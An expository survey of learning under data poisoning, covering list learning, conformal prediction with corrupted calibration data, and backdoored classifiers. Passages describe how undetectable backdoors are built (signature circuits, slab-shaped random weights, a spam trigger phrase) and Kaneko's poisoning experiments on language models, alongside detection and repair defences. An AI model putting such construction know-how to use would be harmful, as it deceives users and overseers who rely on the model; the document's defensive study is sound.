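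Unlike α, the number of mistakes can be measured from the data. A user who can put a lower limit on the number of genuine examples can train any rule from the class, count its mistakes and get a valid but looser bound.

No learner can improve the bound by more than a factor of two in general, because the adversary can again make both labels equally common for one rare input. If that input makes up 50 of the 1,000 genuine examples and the adversary adds 50 copies with the opposite label, the bound is 5 percent, and guessing the input's label at random gives an expected error of 2.5 percent.

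The algorithm first filters the inputs and then fits a polynomial to the labels that remain. Filtering is necessary because a polynomial can take very large values far from the centre of the data, where a single planted example could dominate the fit. The algorithm compares the training inputs with a clean sample from the known input distribution. When it finds a polynomial that is small on the clean sample but whose sum over the training inputs is too large, it removes the inputs on which the polynomial is largest. It sets the cut-off so that only a small share of the removed examples are genuine.

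Knowing the input distribution is a strong assumption, and the running times are long. For intersections of k linear classifiers with normally distributed inputs in d dimensions, the running time is polynomial in d with an exponent that grows like k⁶ when half of the examples are genuine. If the adversary can corrupt only a limited minority of the examples, the exponent grows like log k. Klivans and colleagues show that learning monotone rules, in which switching an attribute from "no" to "yes" can never turn a positive label negative, takes exponentially many examples when most of them are contaminated.

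### Abstaining where the list disagrees

A user without trusted labels can't choose from a list, but some methods can use the whole list. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) gives a method for training a classifier from positive examples and a sample of unlabelled inputs that resembles the true input distribution. If the unlabelled data are heavily corrupted, a list decoder may supply several candidate distributions, only one of which is suitable. The method still works with such a list if the list is short and the positive examples are genuine.

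A more general approach turns the list into an abstaining classifier, which answers only when every classifier on the list gives the same label. With the three sources, it labels 1 to 5 negative and 16 to 20 positive, and abstains on the ten inputs in between, so it labels 17.5 positive and abstains on 7.5. A robustly-reliable learner that ignores the sources and allows for 40 corrupted examples would instead abstain on everything, because no threshold disagrees with more than 30 of the 60 labels.

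If one classifier on the list has error at most ε, the abstaining classifier gives wrong answers on at most a fraction ε of all inputs, because whenever the whole list agrees on a wrong label, the accurate classifier is wrong too. Extra classifiers can't add errors, but they can reduce coverage. With α = 1/3, the adversary can use one source to label everything positive and the other to label everything negative, so the abstaining classifier never answers.

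The remaining errors can be a large share of the answers. The ten thresholds from 1 to 19 agree only on inputs below 1 and above 19, so the coverage is 10 percent. If the true threshold is 0, the classifier mislabels every input below 1, which is 5 percent of all inputs but half of those it answers. The guarantee also doesn't determine which answers are wrong, so an instance-targeted adversary may be able to place an error on the input it targets.

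Following the majority of the list to raise coverage would be unsafe. Two of the three thresholds classify 7.5 as negative, but this is not evidence that the label is right, because the adversary may have supplied both thresholds. Votes among separately trained models support a label only because the corruption budget limits how many of them the adversary can affect.

Trusted labels can raise coverage safely if one classifier on the list is always right. A trusted person labels every input on which the classifier abstains, and the learner deletes the list members that got that input wrong. Each label removes at least one member, so a list of m classifiers leads to at most m − 1 abstentions before all the remaining members agree everywhere, or two abstentions with the three sources. If the best classifier on the list is accurate but not perfect, one of its few mistakes could remove it, so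 the learner should delete a classifier only after several mistakes.

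## Sets of labels for each input

A list of classifiers helps only a user who can find out which of them is accurate. With a set of labels for each input, the user chooses among labels for that input instead. Researchers build such sets in two ways. In list PAC learning, they limit the size of the sets and study which hypothesis classes can be learned within that limit. In conformal prediction, they fix how often the sets must contain the true label and let the size vary.

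### Sets of at most k labels

*A Characterization of List Learnability* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2022) extends the usual learning model to learners that return a set of at most k labels for each new input. The learner's error is the probability that this set does not contain the true label. A class is k-list learnable if some learner, given enough examples, has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every ε and δ. The limit k does not depend on ε or δ.

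*An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets* (2026) gives a class of six rules on two inputs in which a second label helps.

| Rule | Label of the first input | Label of the second input |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 6 |
| F | 1 | 6 |

Once the learner knows the label of one input, two labels are still possible for the other. If the first input has label 3, for example, the true rule is B or C, so the second input has label 2 or 4. A learner that must pick one label may be wrong, but it would always include the correct label if it could output both.

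The k-DS dimension, which generalizes a measure introduced by Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, measures how many inputs a class can leave undecided in this way. Two rules are neighbours at an input in a group if they give that input different labels and agree on the rest of the group. The k-DS dimension is the size of the largest group for which the class contains a finite set of rules, each with at least k neighbours in the set at every input of the group. In the table, each rule has exactly one neighbour at each input, so the 1-DS dimension is 2. The 2-DS dimension is 1, because either input on its own can have three different labels, but no rule has two neighbours at an input when the group contains both. For k = 3 the dimension is 0, since the learner can return every possible label. With only two labels, the 1-DS dimension is the VC dimension.

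Charikar and Pabbaraju proved that a class is k-list learnable exactly when its k-DS dimension is finite. If the dimension is infinite, there are arbitrarily large groups of inputs, each with a finite set of rules from the class, for which knowing the labels of all the inputs but one always leaves at least k + 1 possible labels for the last. If the true rule is a random member of that set, any k labels miss the true one with probability at least 1/(k + 1). The learner keeps meeting inputs it hasn't seen, because these groups can be far larger than the training set.

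Raising the set size k can make an unlearnable class learnable. In an example from Charikar and Pabbaraju, the inputs are the whole numbers. The inputs 1, 2 and 3 can each have any of three labels, every later input can have either of two, and the class contains all combinations. The training data contain no information about the label of an unseen later input, so the class can't be learned with single labels. It can be learned with sets of two labels, because two labels cover every later input and the 2-DS dimension is therefore only 3. But for later inputs, those sets exclude only labels that the class already excluded.

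The number of examples that list learning needs was settled only in 2026. The original bound grew like k⁶d√d/ε, where d is the k-DS dimension. *An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets* reduced the factor k⁶ to k, and *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (Pabbaraju, 2026) then removed the factors k and √d. On the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough and, in general, necessary. For single labels the bound has an explicit constant, and about 3,000 examples are enough when d = 10, ε = 5% and δ = 1%.

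### List learning and corrupted data

This theory assumes clean data, and Charikar and Pabbaraju call their setting noise-free. Both papers also cover the agnostic case, where no rule has to be perfect, but the training examples must still be independent draws from the same distribution as the test inputs.

The agnostic results cover one weak kind of corruption. Suppose a share η of the training examples comes from a distribution that the adversary fixed in advance. The true rule has an error of at most η on this mixture, so an agnostic list learner has an error of at most η + ε. Clean inputs make up a share 1 − η, so the error on them is at most (η + ε)/(1 − η), or 12.2% for η = 10% and ε = 1%. The argument fails if the adversary looks at the sample before choosing its examples.

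That bound doesn't improve with k, because the agnostic guarantee compares the sets with the best single rule. The earlier argument about a rare input suggests that sets could do better. To defeat a set of k labels, the adversary must show the rare input with k different false labels, each as often as the true one. It can do this if the rare input has probability at most η/(k(1 − η)). For η = 10%, the error this attack forces falls from 11.1% with one label to 5.6% with two.

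The learner that achieves the optimal bound may be fragile, because it relies on the one-inclusion graph algorithm, which can fail under the clean-label attack that Larsen and colleagues studied. Minimising training error instead would not always work, because with infinitely many labels it can fail even on clean data.

The closest results on altered data come from research on privacy. *Private List Learnability vs. Online List Learnability* (Hanneke, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studies list learners with differential privacy, which means that replacing one training example barely changes the probability of any outcome. At a privacy level of 0.1, ten replacements multiply a probability by at most e, or about 2.7, apart from a small added term. If the set for some input misses the true label with probability 1 percent on clean data, ten replacements can raise that probability to at most slightly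 more than 2.7 percent.

However, private list learning is impossible for some classes that are easy to learn without privacy. Suppose the labels are 0, 1 and 2, and a larger input never has a smaller label. A learner that sees the inputs one at a time and returns two labels for each can make at most one mistake. It returns {0, 2} until an input turns out to have the label 1. All smaller inputs must then have the label 0 or 1, and all larger ones 1 or 2, so it makes no more mistakes. Hanneke and colleagues prove that no private learner can learn this class with sets of two labels when the inputs can be any whole number.

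Even one false label can make the non-private learner fail. If the inputs 1 to 10 have the label 0 and an adversary labels 3 as 1, the learner returns {1, 2} for every input from 4 to 10 and so omits the true label. A learner can prevent this as a robustly-reliable learner does, by returning every label that some rule with at most b training mistakes gives to the input. But the set may then contain all three labels, exceeding the limit of two.

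Some work on corrupted data covers classifiers that predict a single label from many classes. *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers* (2026) studies nasty noise, extending a framework that tolerates a constant rate of malicious noise with two labels if the inputs are concentrated and a margin separates the classes. Having more labels can make noise harder to handle. Efficient algorithms can learn linear classifiers from randomly wrong labels when there are two classes, but with more classes, a lower bound rules out a broad family of efficient algorithms that would work for every input distribution.

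### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no hypothesis class. In its most common version, the user sets aside some labelled examples, called the calibration data, and trains a classifier on the rest. A score then measures how badly a label fits an input, for example 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to that label. With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90 percent, the method has three steps:

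1. Compute the score of each calibration example with its recorded label.
2. Take the 90th smallest of the 99 scores as the cut-off.
3. For a new input, return every label whose score is at or below the cut-off.

If the classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 70 percent for "cat", 25 percent for "dog" and 5 percent for "fox", the scores are 0.30, 0.75 and 0.95. With a cut-off of 0.85, the set is {cat, dog}.

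The 90 percent target is the probability that the set contains the true label. Researchers also call this probability coverage, but it differs from the coverage of an abstaining classifier. The guarantee requires the calibration and test examples to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. If there are no ties, the score of the test input's true label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when combined with the 99 calibration scores. It is at or below the cut-off exactly when it is among the 90 smallest of these 100 scores, which happens with probability 90 percent, and ties can only raise this probability.

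For n calibration examples and a target of 1 − α, the cut-off is the score with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. A 90 percent target needs at least nine examples, because with fewer the rank would exceed n.

*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) points out that the guarantee holds however inaccurate the classifier is, but that better scores give smaller sets. If the scores were random numbers, each label would have a 90 percent chance of inclusion, so with ten classes the average set would contain nine labels.

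The guarantee is also an average over inputs, so the sets could contain the true label for 90 percent of inputs and never for the other 10 percent. An input that an adversary targets may be among that 10 percent.

### P-values, credibility and confidence

The scores also give each label a p-value of (k + 1)/(n + 1), where k is the number of calibration scores at least as high as the label's score. A low p-value means that few calibration examples fitted their own labels as badly as the input fits this label. The 90 percent set contains exactly the labels whose p-values exceed 10 percent. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) defines the sets this way and detects poisoning with a cautious statistical test of whether two datasets lead to different sets.

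Credibility and confidence summarise the p-values. Credibility is the largest p-value, and confidence is 100 percent minus the second largest. If "cat" has a p-value of 62 percent, "dog" 4 percent and "fox" 1 percent, then "cat" has a credibility of 62 percent and a confidence of 96 percent. This confidence is the highest coverage target at which the set contains only "cat".

Confidence can be high even when no label fits. With p-values of 3, 1 and 1 percent, the confidence is 99 percent, but the credibility is 3 percent and the 90 percent set is empty. This can happen when an input is unlike the calibration data. Neither the confidence nor the credibility is the probability that "cat" is the right label.

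### Poisoned calibration data

An adversary who can replace calibration examples can move the cut-off in either direction. The cut-off is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If the adversary replaces the ten highest scores with very low ones, the cut-off drops to what was the 80th smallest score, and coverage falls from 90 to 80 percent. If the adversary instead replaces the ten lowest scores with very high ones, the cut-off becomes one of the fake scores. Every label then scores below it, so every set contains all the labels. The adversary can carry out this second attack just by changing labels, because an example that the classifier labels correctly with near certainty gets a very high score once its recorded label is wrong.

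Raising the rank of the cut-off by b protects coverage against b replacements. On clean data, 89 scores lie below the cut-off, which is the 90th smallest score. After b replacements, at most 89 + b scores lie below that value, so the score with rank 90 + b is at least as high as the original cut-off. Any true label that the original cut-off would have included is therefore still in the set.

| Rank of the cut-off | Replacements that coverage withstands | Coverage on clean data | Replacements that make every set full |
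|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 92 | 2 | 92% | 8 |
| 95 | 5 | 95% | 5 |
| 99 | 9 | 99% | 1 |

Protecting coverage thus makes it easier for the adversary to produce useless sets, much as a stricter threshold in Chow's rule makes it easier to force abstentions. Guarding against ten replacements would require the score at rank 100, which doesn't exist, so the sets would have to contain every label. More calibration data reduces the problem if the number of corrupted examples stays fixed. With 9,999 scores, guarding against ten replacements raises coverage on clean data by only 0.1 percentage points.

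With n scores, each replacement moves a p-value by at most 1/(n + 1), and so changes credibility and confidence by at most that much. For example, with 99 scores and two replacements, a reported confidence of 96 percent could have been anything from 94 to 98 percent on clean data.

The coverage guarantee holds for any classifier, so poisoned training data can't break it as long as the calibration and test examples remain exchangeable. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, warn that the guarantee may fail in practice. An adversary who knows the calibration examples could make the classifier perform differently on them than on new inputs. Even without that knowledge, the adversary can make the sets much larger by degrading the classifier, or change the set for a particular input.

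A backdoor breaks the guarantee in another way, because the test input carries a trigger that the calibration inputs lack. Some versions of conformal prediction account for altered test inputs by returning a larger set, based on the worst effect that any allowed alteration could have had on the score. They therefore need a limit on the size of the alteration.

### Reliable Prediction Sets

Scholten and Günnemann report that most earlier work on poisoning protected only the average coverage, and only against corrupted calibration data. Their method, Reliable Prediction Sets, uses voting twice to certify the set for each input against corruption of both the training and the calibration data.

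First, the method takes a vote among models trained on separate parts of the training data, as Levine and Feizi do. If the share of models that vote for a label is π, the label's score is e^π divided by the sum of the same quantity over all labels, so a higher score here means a better fit. Using the raw shares as scores gave larger sets in the paper's tests.

Second, it splits the calibration data, computes a separate cut-off and label set from each part, and keeps only the labels that appear in enough of these sets. With 22 parts and a 90 percent target, a label must appear in at least 18 sets. Adding, deleting or relabelling one calibration example affects only one set. Four changes therefore can't remove a label that appears in all 22 sets, but five might. Adding a label that appears in two sets or fewer takes more than 15 changes. The method therefore certifies much larger budgets against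 added labels than against removed ones.

Poisoned training data are harder to guard against because they can change the model, which can alter both the test input's scores and the calibration scores that determine the cut-off. The method computes the lowest score the adversary could give a label and the highest cut-off the adversary could produce. It certifies that the label stays in the set only if the lowest score reaches the highest cut-off.

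Scholten and Günnemann tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They used 1,000 images for calibration. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a 90 percent target.

| What the adversary can change | Parts | Coverage on clean data | Average set size | Sets certified not to lose a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration data | 22 | 90.2% | 0.94 | Over 93%, for 4 changes |
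| Training data | 100 | 90.7% | 3.18 | Over 34%, for 4 changes |
| Both | 100 for training, 40 for calibration | 92% | 3.41 | Over 31%, for 3 changes to each |

An average size of 0.94 means at least 6 percent of the sets were empty, and an empty set can't lose a label. In the same experiment, over 87 percent of the sets were certified not to gain a label after 15 changes to the calibration data. Splitting the training data more than triples the average size, because each model learns from only about 500 images.

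The loss is much greater with more classes. When Scholten and Günnemann split the CIFAR-100 training data into ten parts, each model was right about 30 percent of the time, compared with at least 70 percent for a model trained on all the data, and the average set held more than 42 of the 100 labels. With 100 parts, starting from models pretrained on a larger image collection reduced the average from about 43 labels to 18, but the certificates don't cover corruption of the pretraining data. Splitting only the calibration data had little effect, and the average set stayed below four labels for up to 26 parts.

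Computing time isn't a serious obstacle. Training 100 models on parts of CIFAR-10 took 2.4 hours, slightly less than training one model on all of it, and computing the certificates took about a minute.

The proof that the combined sets reach the target coverage on clean data has a gap. It assumes that the sets from different calibration parts are independent, but they all concern the same test input, and many of them tend to miss the true label at once when that input is unusual. The shortfall appears to be small. With 22 parts of 45 examples each, no ties and the usual cut-offs, the calculated coverage is about 88 percent instead of 90. Measured coverage was above 90 percent in all three experiments.

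The certificates guarantee only stability, so a certified set can still lack the true label. The results in the table also start from clean data. As with the simple vote, the certificates remain valid if the data are already corrupted, but the two kinds of certificate swap roles. If no change within the budget can add a label, the set already contains every label that the clean data would have produced. The certificate against added labels therefore protects a user from an earlier attack that removed the true label.

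Later research has mostly dealt with altered test inputs. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives an overview of robust conformal methods and describes only one, Reliable Prediction Sets, as protecting against poisoned training data. It also says this method protects against altered test inputs, which Scholten and Günnemann do not claim.

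## What a confidence score can mean when the training data are not trusted

A system can report several numbers next to a label, including conformal credibility and certified budgets. People call many of them confidence, but they mean different things, and the same attack can make some useless while others stay valid.

Suppose a company trains a neural network to filter spam, using 100,000 emails. An adversary contributed 50 of them, all spam emails that contain a secret phrase and are labeled "legitimate". The trained network classifies ordinary mail as well as it would have without those 50 emails, but it labels any email with the phrase as legitimate. The adversary now sends the company a scam that contains the phrase.

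### Six scores for one triggered email

The most common score is the softmax probability, the number between 0 and 1 that a neural network usually gives each label. The table compares it with five alternatives.

| Score | What a high value means | What has to be true for it to support the label |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | The network's output for this label is far above its other outputs | High outputs go with correct labels |
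| Calibrated probability | The network was usually right on test inputs with this score | The new input is like the test inputs |
| Agreement among models | Most of the models give this label | The adversary has not influenced most of them, and clean models would be right |
| Closeness to training examples | Similar training examples carry this label | Those examples have true labels |
| Conformal credibility | The label fits the input as well as the labels of many calibration examples fit theirs | The input and the calibration examples are exchangeable |
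| Certified budget (correctness) | The label is right unless the adversary corrupted many examples | The corruption is within the budget, and the true rule is in the hypothesis class |

Training raises the softmax probability of each example's recorded label, so the planted emails make the network give "legitimate" a high probability whenever the phrase occurs. The scam might get a probability of 99.9 percent for "legitimate". The training examples most similar to it are probably the planted ones, so a confidence score based on similarity to the training data would also support the wrong label.

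Credibility doesn't help detect the scam either. If the conformal score is 1 minus the softmax probability, the wrong label has a score of 0.001. If 60 of 99 calibration emails have scores at least that high, its credibility is 61 percent, which is quite normal. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover inputs with a trigger.

To use a vote, the company could split the data into 50 parts and train a model on each. If the planted emails fall into the parts at random, they reach about 32 of the models on average. If all of those models learn the backdoor, "legitimate" wins by 32 votes to 18. That margin gives a valid certificate that the result is stable against at most seven added emails, but the certificate doesn't cover the 50 planted ones.

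A robustly-reliable learner can also label the scam legitimate, but if the true rule is in its class and the other labels are true, the budget it gives with that answer will be below 50. A user who insists on a budget of at least 50 would therefore reject the answer. However, if the class is flexible enough for spam, the learner may abstain on almost everything.

### Calibration is an average

A classifier is calibrated if, for every p, a fraction p of the labels it gives with confidence p are right. Suppose the company tests its filter on 10,000 ordinary emails. The filter labels 5,000 of them with 99.9 percent confidence, and 4,995 of those labels are right, so its confidence in that group exactly matches its accuracy.

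None of the test emails contained the secret phrase, so the test result would have been the same whatever label and confidence the network gave to emails with the phrase. Even if the test had included the scam, the accuracy of its group would have fallen only from 99.90 to 99.88 percent.

Alam and Saalmann (2026), in their MIT lecture notes *Backdoors in ML*, point out that a classifier's accuracy can be high overall and poor on the inputs a user cares about. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier and checks the result on its own customer data. Such checks measure overall accuracy well but miss errors on rare inputs.

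Correcting the scores doesn't solve this. One standard method replaces each score with the classifier's accuracy on test inputs with similar scores, so the scam gets the same corrected score as the 5,000 ordinary emails. Checking calibration separately for different kinds of email would reveal the problem only if one kind were "emails with the phrase", and the company doesn't know the phrase.

Once the adversary uses the backdoor, the filter is no longer calibrated. If 500 scams that use the backdoor arrive along with 5,000 ordinary emails in the same group, the filter is right on 90.8 percent of the group instead of 99.9 percent. The company can measure this drop only after it learns the scams' true labels.

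### Why a clean inspection proves little

A suspicious user could examine the model itself instead of its test results. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues asked whether this can work when the adversary is the firm that trains the model. The firm returns a classifier and keeps a secret key that lets it change the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. This backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell such classifiers from honestly trained ones.

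Under that definition, a large family of confidence scores can't warn the user that a model has a backdoor. Suppose an efficient program rates how trustworthy a model is, and 90 percent of honest models pass. Nearly as many backdoored models must pass too, because otherwise the program could tell the two kinds apart, which contradicts the definition. The same argument applies to any score that an efficient program computes from the model and an input chosen without the key.

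Their first construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check:

1. The firm adds a small circuit to the classifier that checks whether the last few digits of the input form a valid signature.
2. If they do, the classifier reverses its answer. Otherwise, it answers as before.
3. To get a loan approved, the firm tells the customer which digits to put at the end of the requested amount.

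Nobody without the key can forge a signature, so only the key holder can efficiently find an input on which the two classifiers differ. The circuit could also set the confidence to 99.9 percent whenever it reverses the answer. This works for any model, but only if the user can't look inside it. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Choi and Wu, 2026), notes from the same course, points out that someone with the weights could find the circuit, and that randomizing the last digits disables it.

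The second construction is meant to go undetected even by someone who inspects all the weights. It applies to networks whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The firm draws these weights from what looks like a normal distribution but is concentrated in thin parallel slabs, whose direction is the secret key. Finding the slabs is as hard as a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is intractable.

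Later work cast doubt on how much this key helps its owner. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing that someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides. As they describe it, the problem is with the key's power, not with the proof that the two kinds of model look alike. But a backdoor is a much weaker threat if it gives its owner no advantage. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, says that Gunn, Christ and Vafa found technical issues in the 2022 paper and that further work is needed to clarify the situation.

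Bogdanov and colleagues' construction avoids this weakness. Their networks start with a fixed random layer that compresses n input values into m. The trainer picks a secret list z of n values, each +1 or -1, then draws the layer so that it maps z almost to zero. Adding z to any input therefore hardly changes the layer's output, so the altered input gets nearly the same scores as the original. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find any pair of different inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

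Even unlimited computing power doesn't reveal this backdoor reliably. The best possible test has an advantage of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. With n = 10,000 inputs compressed into m = 100, that is on the order of 10 percent, while the key's power grows like 2^(n/m), or 2¹⁰⁰. However, unlike the spam backdoor, which changes the label, the key makes distant inputs look alike. The layers after the first must also neither shrink nor stretch distances too much. For broader classes of networks and language models, Bogdanov and colleagues describe constructions based on program obfuscation, which they consider far from practical.

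### Adversaries who supply only data

All these backdoors require an adversary who controls the training randomness or the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an adversary who works only through the labels of poisoned examples can't hide a backdoor cryptographically.

If training on 1,000 labelled examples installs a backdoor, a defender with 1,000 such examples, some with the trigger and some without, can run the same training to learn the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. An adversary therefore can't use this method to install a backdoor whose rule is too hard to learn.

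Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, the attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger rule rose together. When the trigger depended on a random key that makes the rule as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem, neither did better than guessing.

This is of little immediate help to the spam company, because Kaneko's result requires labelled examples of the trigger, and the company has none until it has caught some scams. The proof also requires the poisoned examples to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor will work, so it doesn't cover attacks that tune the training inputs to a secret key.

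### Detecting the trigger when it arrives

The argument against inspection applies only to examining the model alone or with inputs chosen without the key. A triggered input depends on the key, so it may reveal the backdoor. In the loan example, changing the last digits at random destroys the signature and restores the normal answer. Choi and Wu suggest comparing each input's label with the labels of its neighbours, but the defender has to choose in advance how distant those neighbours can be, and an adversary can build a backdoor that evades the check for any fixed distance.

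Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when such detection is possible in principle. They define a game with four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original classifier f from a given class.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
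4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored classifier with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which.

The defender can read the classifier and draw as many new inputs as needed, but their labels come from the suspicious classifier itself.

The attacker must choose f before the trigger is known. To see why, suppose the class consists of classifiers that label exactly one input positive. An attacker who knew the trigger could pick an f that is positive on it, then move the positive label to a random other input. Whether the defender received f or the altered classifier, the positive input would be in a random place, unrelated to the input the defender was given, so the defender could only guess which classifier it had.

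To detect the trigger, the defender trains a new classifier on inputs labelled by the suspicious one, uses it to predict the label of the input being tested, and repeats this many times. If most predictions differ from the suspicious classifier's label for that input, the defender raises an alarm. The method adapts the vote that Hanneke and colleagues used against poisoned data. It works because a backdoor that affects very few inputs rarely shows up in the new training samples.

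Suppose the VC dimension d is 100 and the backdoor affects a fraction ε of inputs equal to one in a million. Each new classifier can then learn from about 200,000 inputs, and the proof guarantees false alarms on at most about 0.1 percent of ordinary inputs and misses on at most about 0.2 percent of triggers. The defender's overall probability of winning is 1 minus a term of order dε, and no defender can improve on that order. For a VC dimension of a million, the proof's constants guarantee that the defender does better than guessing only if the backdoor affects fewer than about one input in 30 million.

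When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false alarm rate is low. If one input in 10,000 carries the trigger, a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent means about ten false alarms for each real one. The probability of winning the game therefore differs from the probability that a particular alarm is right.

The optimal defence takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues prove that every class that can be learned efficiently also has an efficient defence. Some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently, at least in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared random function.

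No efficient defence exists for classifiers as general as polynomial-size circuits, under strong cryptographic assumptions. The attacker starts with a program whose labels look random, flips the label of one input and scrambles the code so that the exception can't be found efficiently. A defender with unlimited time would detect the trigger, but any efficient one does hardly better than guessing.

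Defence is much easier for some classifiers, such as decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and ends at a leaf, which gives the label. Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and a backdoor may affect at most one input in a trillion. The defender raises an alarm if an input takes 20 or more questions to reach its leaf.

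A random input passes through 20 or more questions less than 0.1 percent of the time, because each leaf that deep receives at most one input in 2²⁰. For a backdoor that affects so few inputs, the trigger must pass through at least 40 questions in the original and backdoored trees combined. If it passes through fewer than 20 in the original tree, as over 99.9 percent of random triggers do, it passes through more than 20 in the backdoored tree and sets off the alarm. This check takes no longer than computing the label.

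Two features of the game limit its use to the spam company. The trigger in the game is drawn at random from the distribution that the defender samples, whereas the spam company's adversary chose its phrase. Also, an input that passes the test gets the original classifier's label, which may be wrong.

### Repairing answers without finding the backdoor

Aaronson points out that an undetectable backdoor may still be removable. A few more steps of training may not remove it, since Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that their signature backdoor can survive such training. They also analysed a method that adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most common answer.

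If 97.7 percent of the noisy copies of an input get the same label, no change to the input smaller than twice the standard deviation of the noise can alter the most common label. But the user has to know roughly how large the adversary's changes are, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate. Alam and Saalmann add that an adversary can make the model wrong throughout a neighbourhood of an input, and the most common label there would then be wrong too.

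A stronger repair uses the structure of the true rule. Alam and Saalmann explain it with a calculator that gives wrong answers for a few unknown sums. To compute x + y safely, the user picks a random number r and enters (x + r) + (y − r), repeats this with other values of r, and takes the most common result.

The same idea works for a rule the user knows is linear. Suppose inputs and labels are whole numbers from 0 to 100, and arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 101. The true rule is 3x + 5, but the model has a backdoor at x = 10. The user picks a random step, such as 7, and queries the model at 17 and 24. The model outputs 56 and 77. Because the rule is linear, the value at 10 must be 2 × 56 − 77 = 35, which is correct.

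Each of the two questions is equally likely to be any of the 101 inputs. If the model is wrong on one input, an attempt fails with probability at most 2/101, and the majority of three attempts fails about 0.1 percent of the time. For a polynomial of degree d, the user needs d + 1 points on a random line. Each attempt then succeeds at least two thirds of the time if the model is wrong on at most a fraction 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs.

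That 0.1 percent probability of error comes from the user's own random choices, so an adversary can't influence it by choosing the input. To make the repair fail on one input, the adversary would have to make the model wrong on many others, which the user could notice by testing the model on trusted examples. High average accuracy alone is not evidence about a triggered input, but it becomes evidence when the true rule has this structure.

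*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to real-valued inputs, where the true labels only have to be close to a linear or polynomial function. It also gives a method that needs more computation but removes every backdoor from a model at once, if the true labels are close to a function in which a few periodic patterns have a large weight. Both methods only need to query the model.

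Like robustly-reliable learners, this defence relies on an assumption about the true rule. That is harder to undermine than an assumption about the model, because the adversary controls the model but not the true labels. The assumption is also very restrictive, and Alam and Saalmann leave open in their notes whether natural language has any comparable structure. The user also needs some trusted examples. With enough of them the user could train a new model, so repairing the existing one is worthwhile only when it takes much less work.

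### From a certified budget to a probability

A certified budget is a number of examples, while a user deciding whether to act on a label usually wants a probability. Balcan and colleagues name the only two events that can make a certified label wrong: the adversary exceeds the budget, or the true rule lies outside the hypothesis class. For a label with budget b, this gives

Pr[wrong label] ≤ Pr[more than b corrupted examples] + Pr[true rule outside the class].

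If the user estimates the first probability at 1 percent and the second at 5 percent, the label is wrong with probability at most 6 percent. This bound holds even if the two events are not independent, and any overlap between them lowers the true figure.

The 6 percent covers all inputs with a budget of at least b together, because neither event depends on the input. With probability at least 94 percent, every one of those labels is right, even if an adversary chose the inputs. By contrast, if 1,000 labels each had an independent 6 percent chance of being wrong, we would expect about 60 errors and would almost certainly see at least one. But if either event occurs, many certified labels may be wrong at once.

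A larger budget reduces only the probability that the number of corrupted examples exceeds it. If the user assigns a 5 percent chance to more than two corrupted examples and a 1 percent chance to more than five, the limit is 10 percent for a budget of two and 6 percent for a budget of five. Both limits include the 5 percent for the hypothesis class, which no budget can reduce. If the learner's certificates can also fail on an unlucky sample, the limit must include that probability too.

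The two estimates must also reflect what the user knows when relying on the label. Suppose they were made before training, and a particular input had only a 50 percent chance of getting a budget of at least b. All the cases with a wrong label could fall within the half where it gets that budget, so once the input has its certificate, the limit on the chance of a wrong label is 12 percent instead of 6.

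For a certificate of stability, the second event is that models trained on clean data would misclassify this input. That event depends on the input, so the user can't use an average error rate as its probability when an adversary picks the input.

### Whether an adversary can have a probability

The 1 percent in this calculation is harder to justify than a measured error rate, partly because adversaries respond to the defence. If a company announces that it trusts labels with a budget of at least five, an adversary who can plant more examples has a reason to plant six, and an estimate based on earlier attacks no longer applies. Records of earlier attacks are also incomplete, because successful backdoors may go unnoticed. Two careful people could estimate the same probability as 1 percent and 20 percent without either making a mistake.

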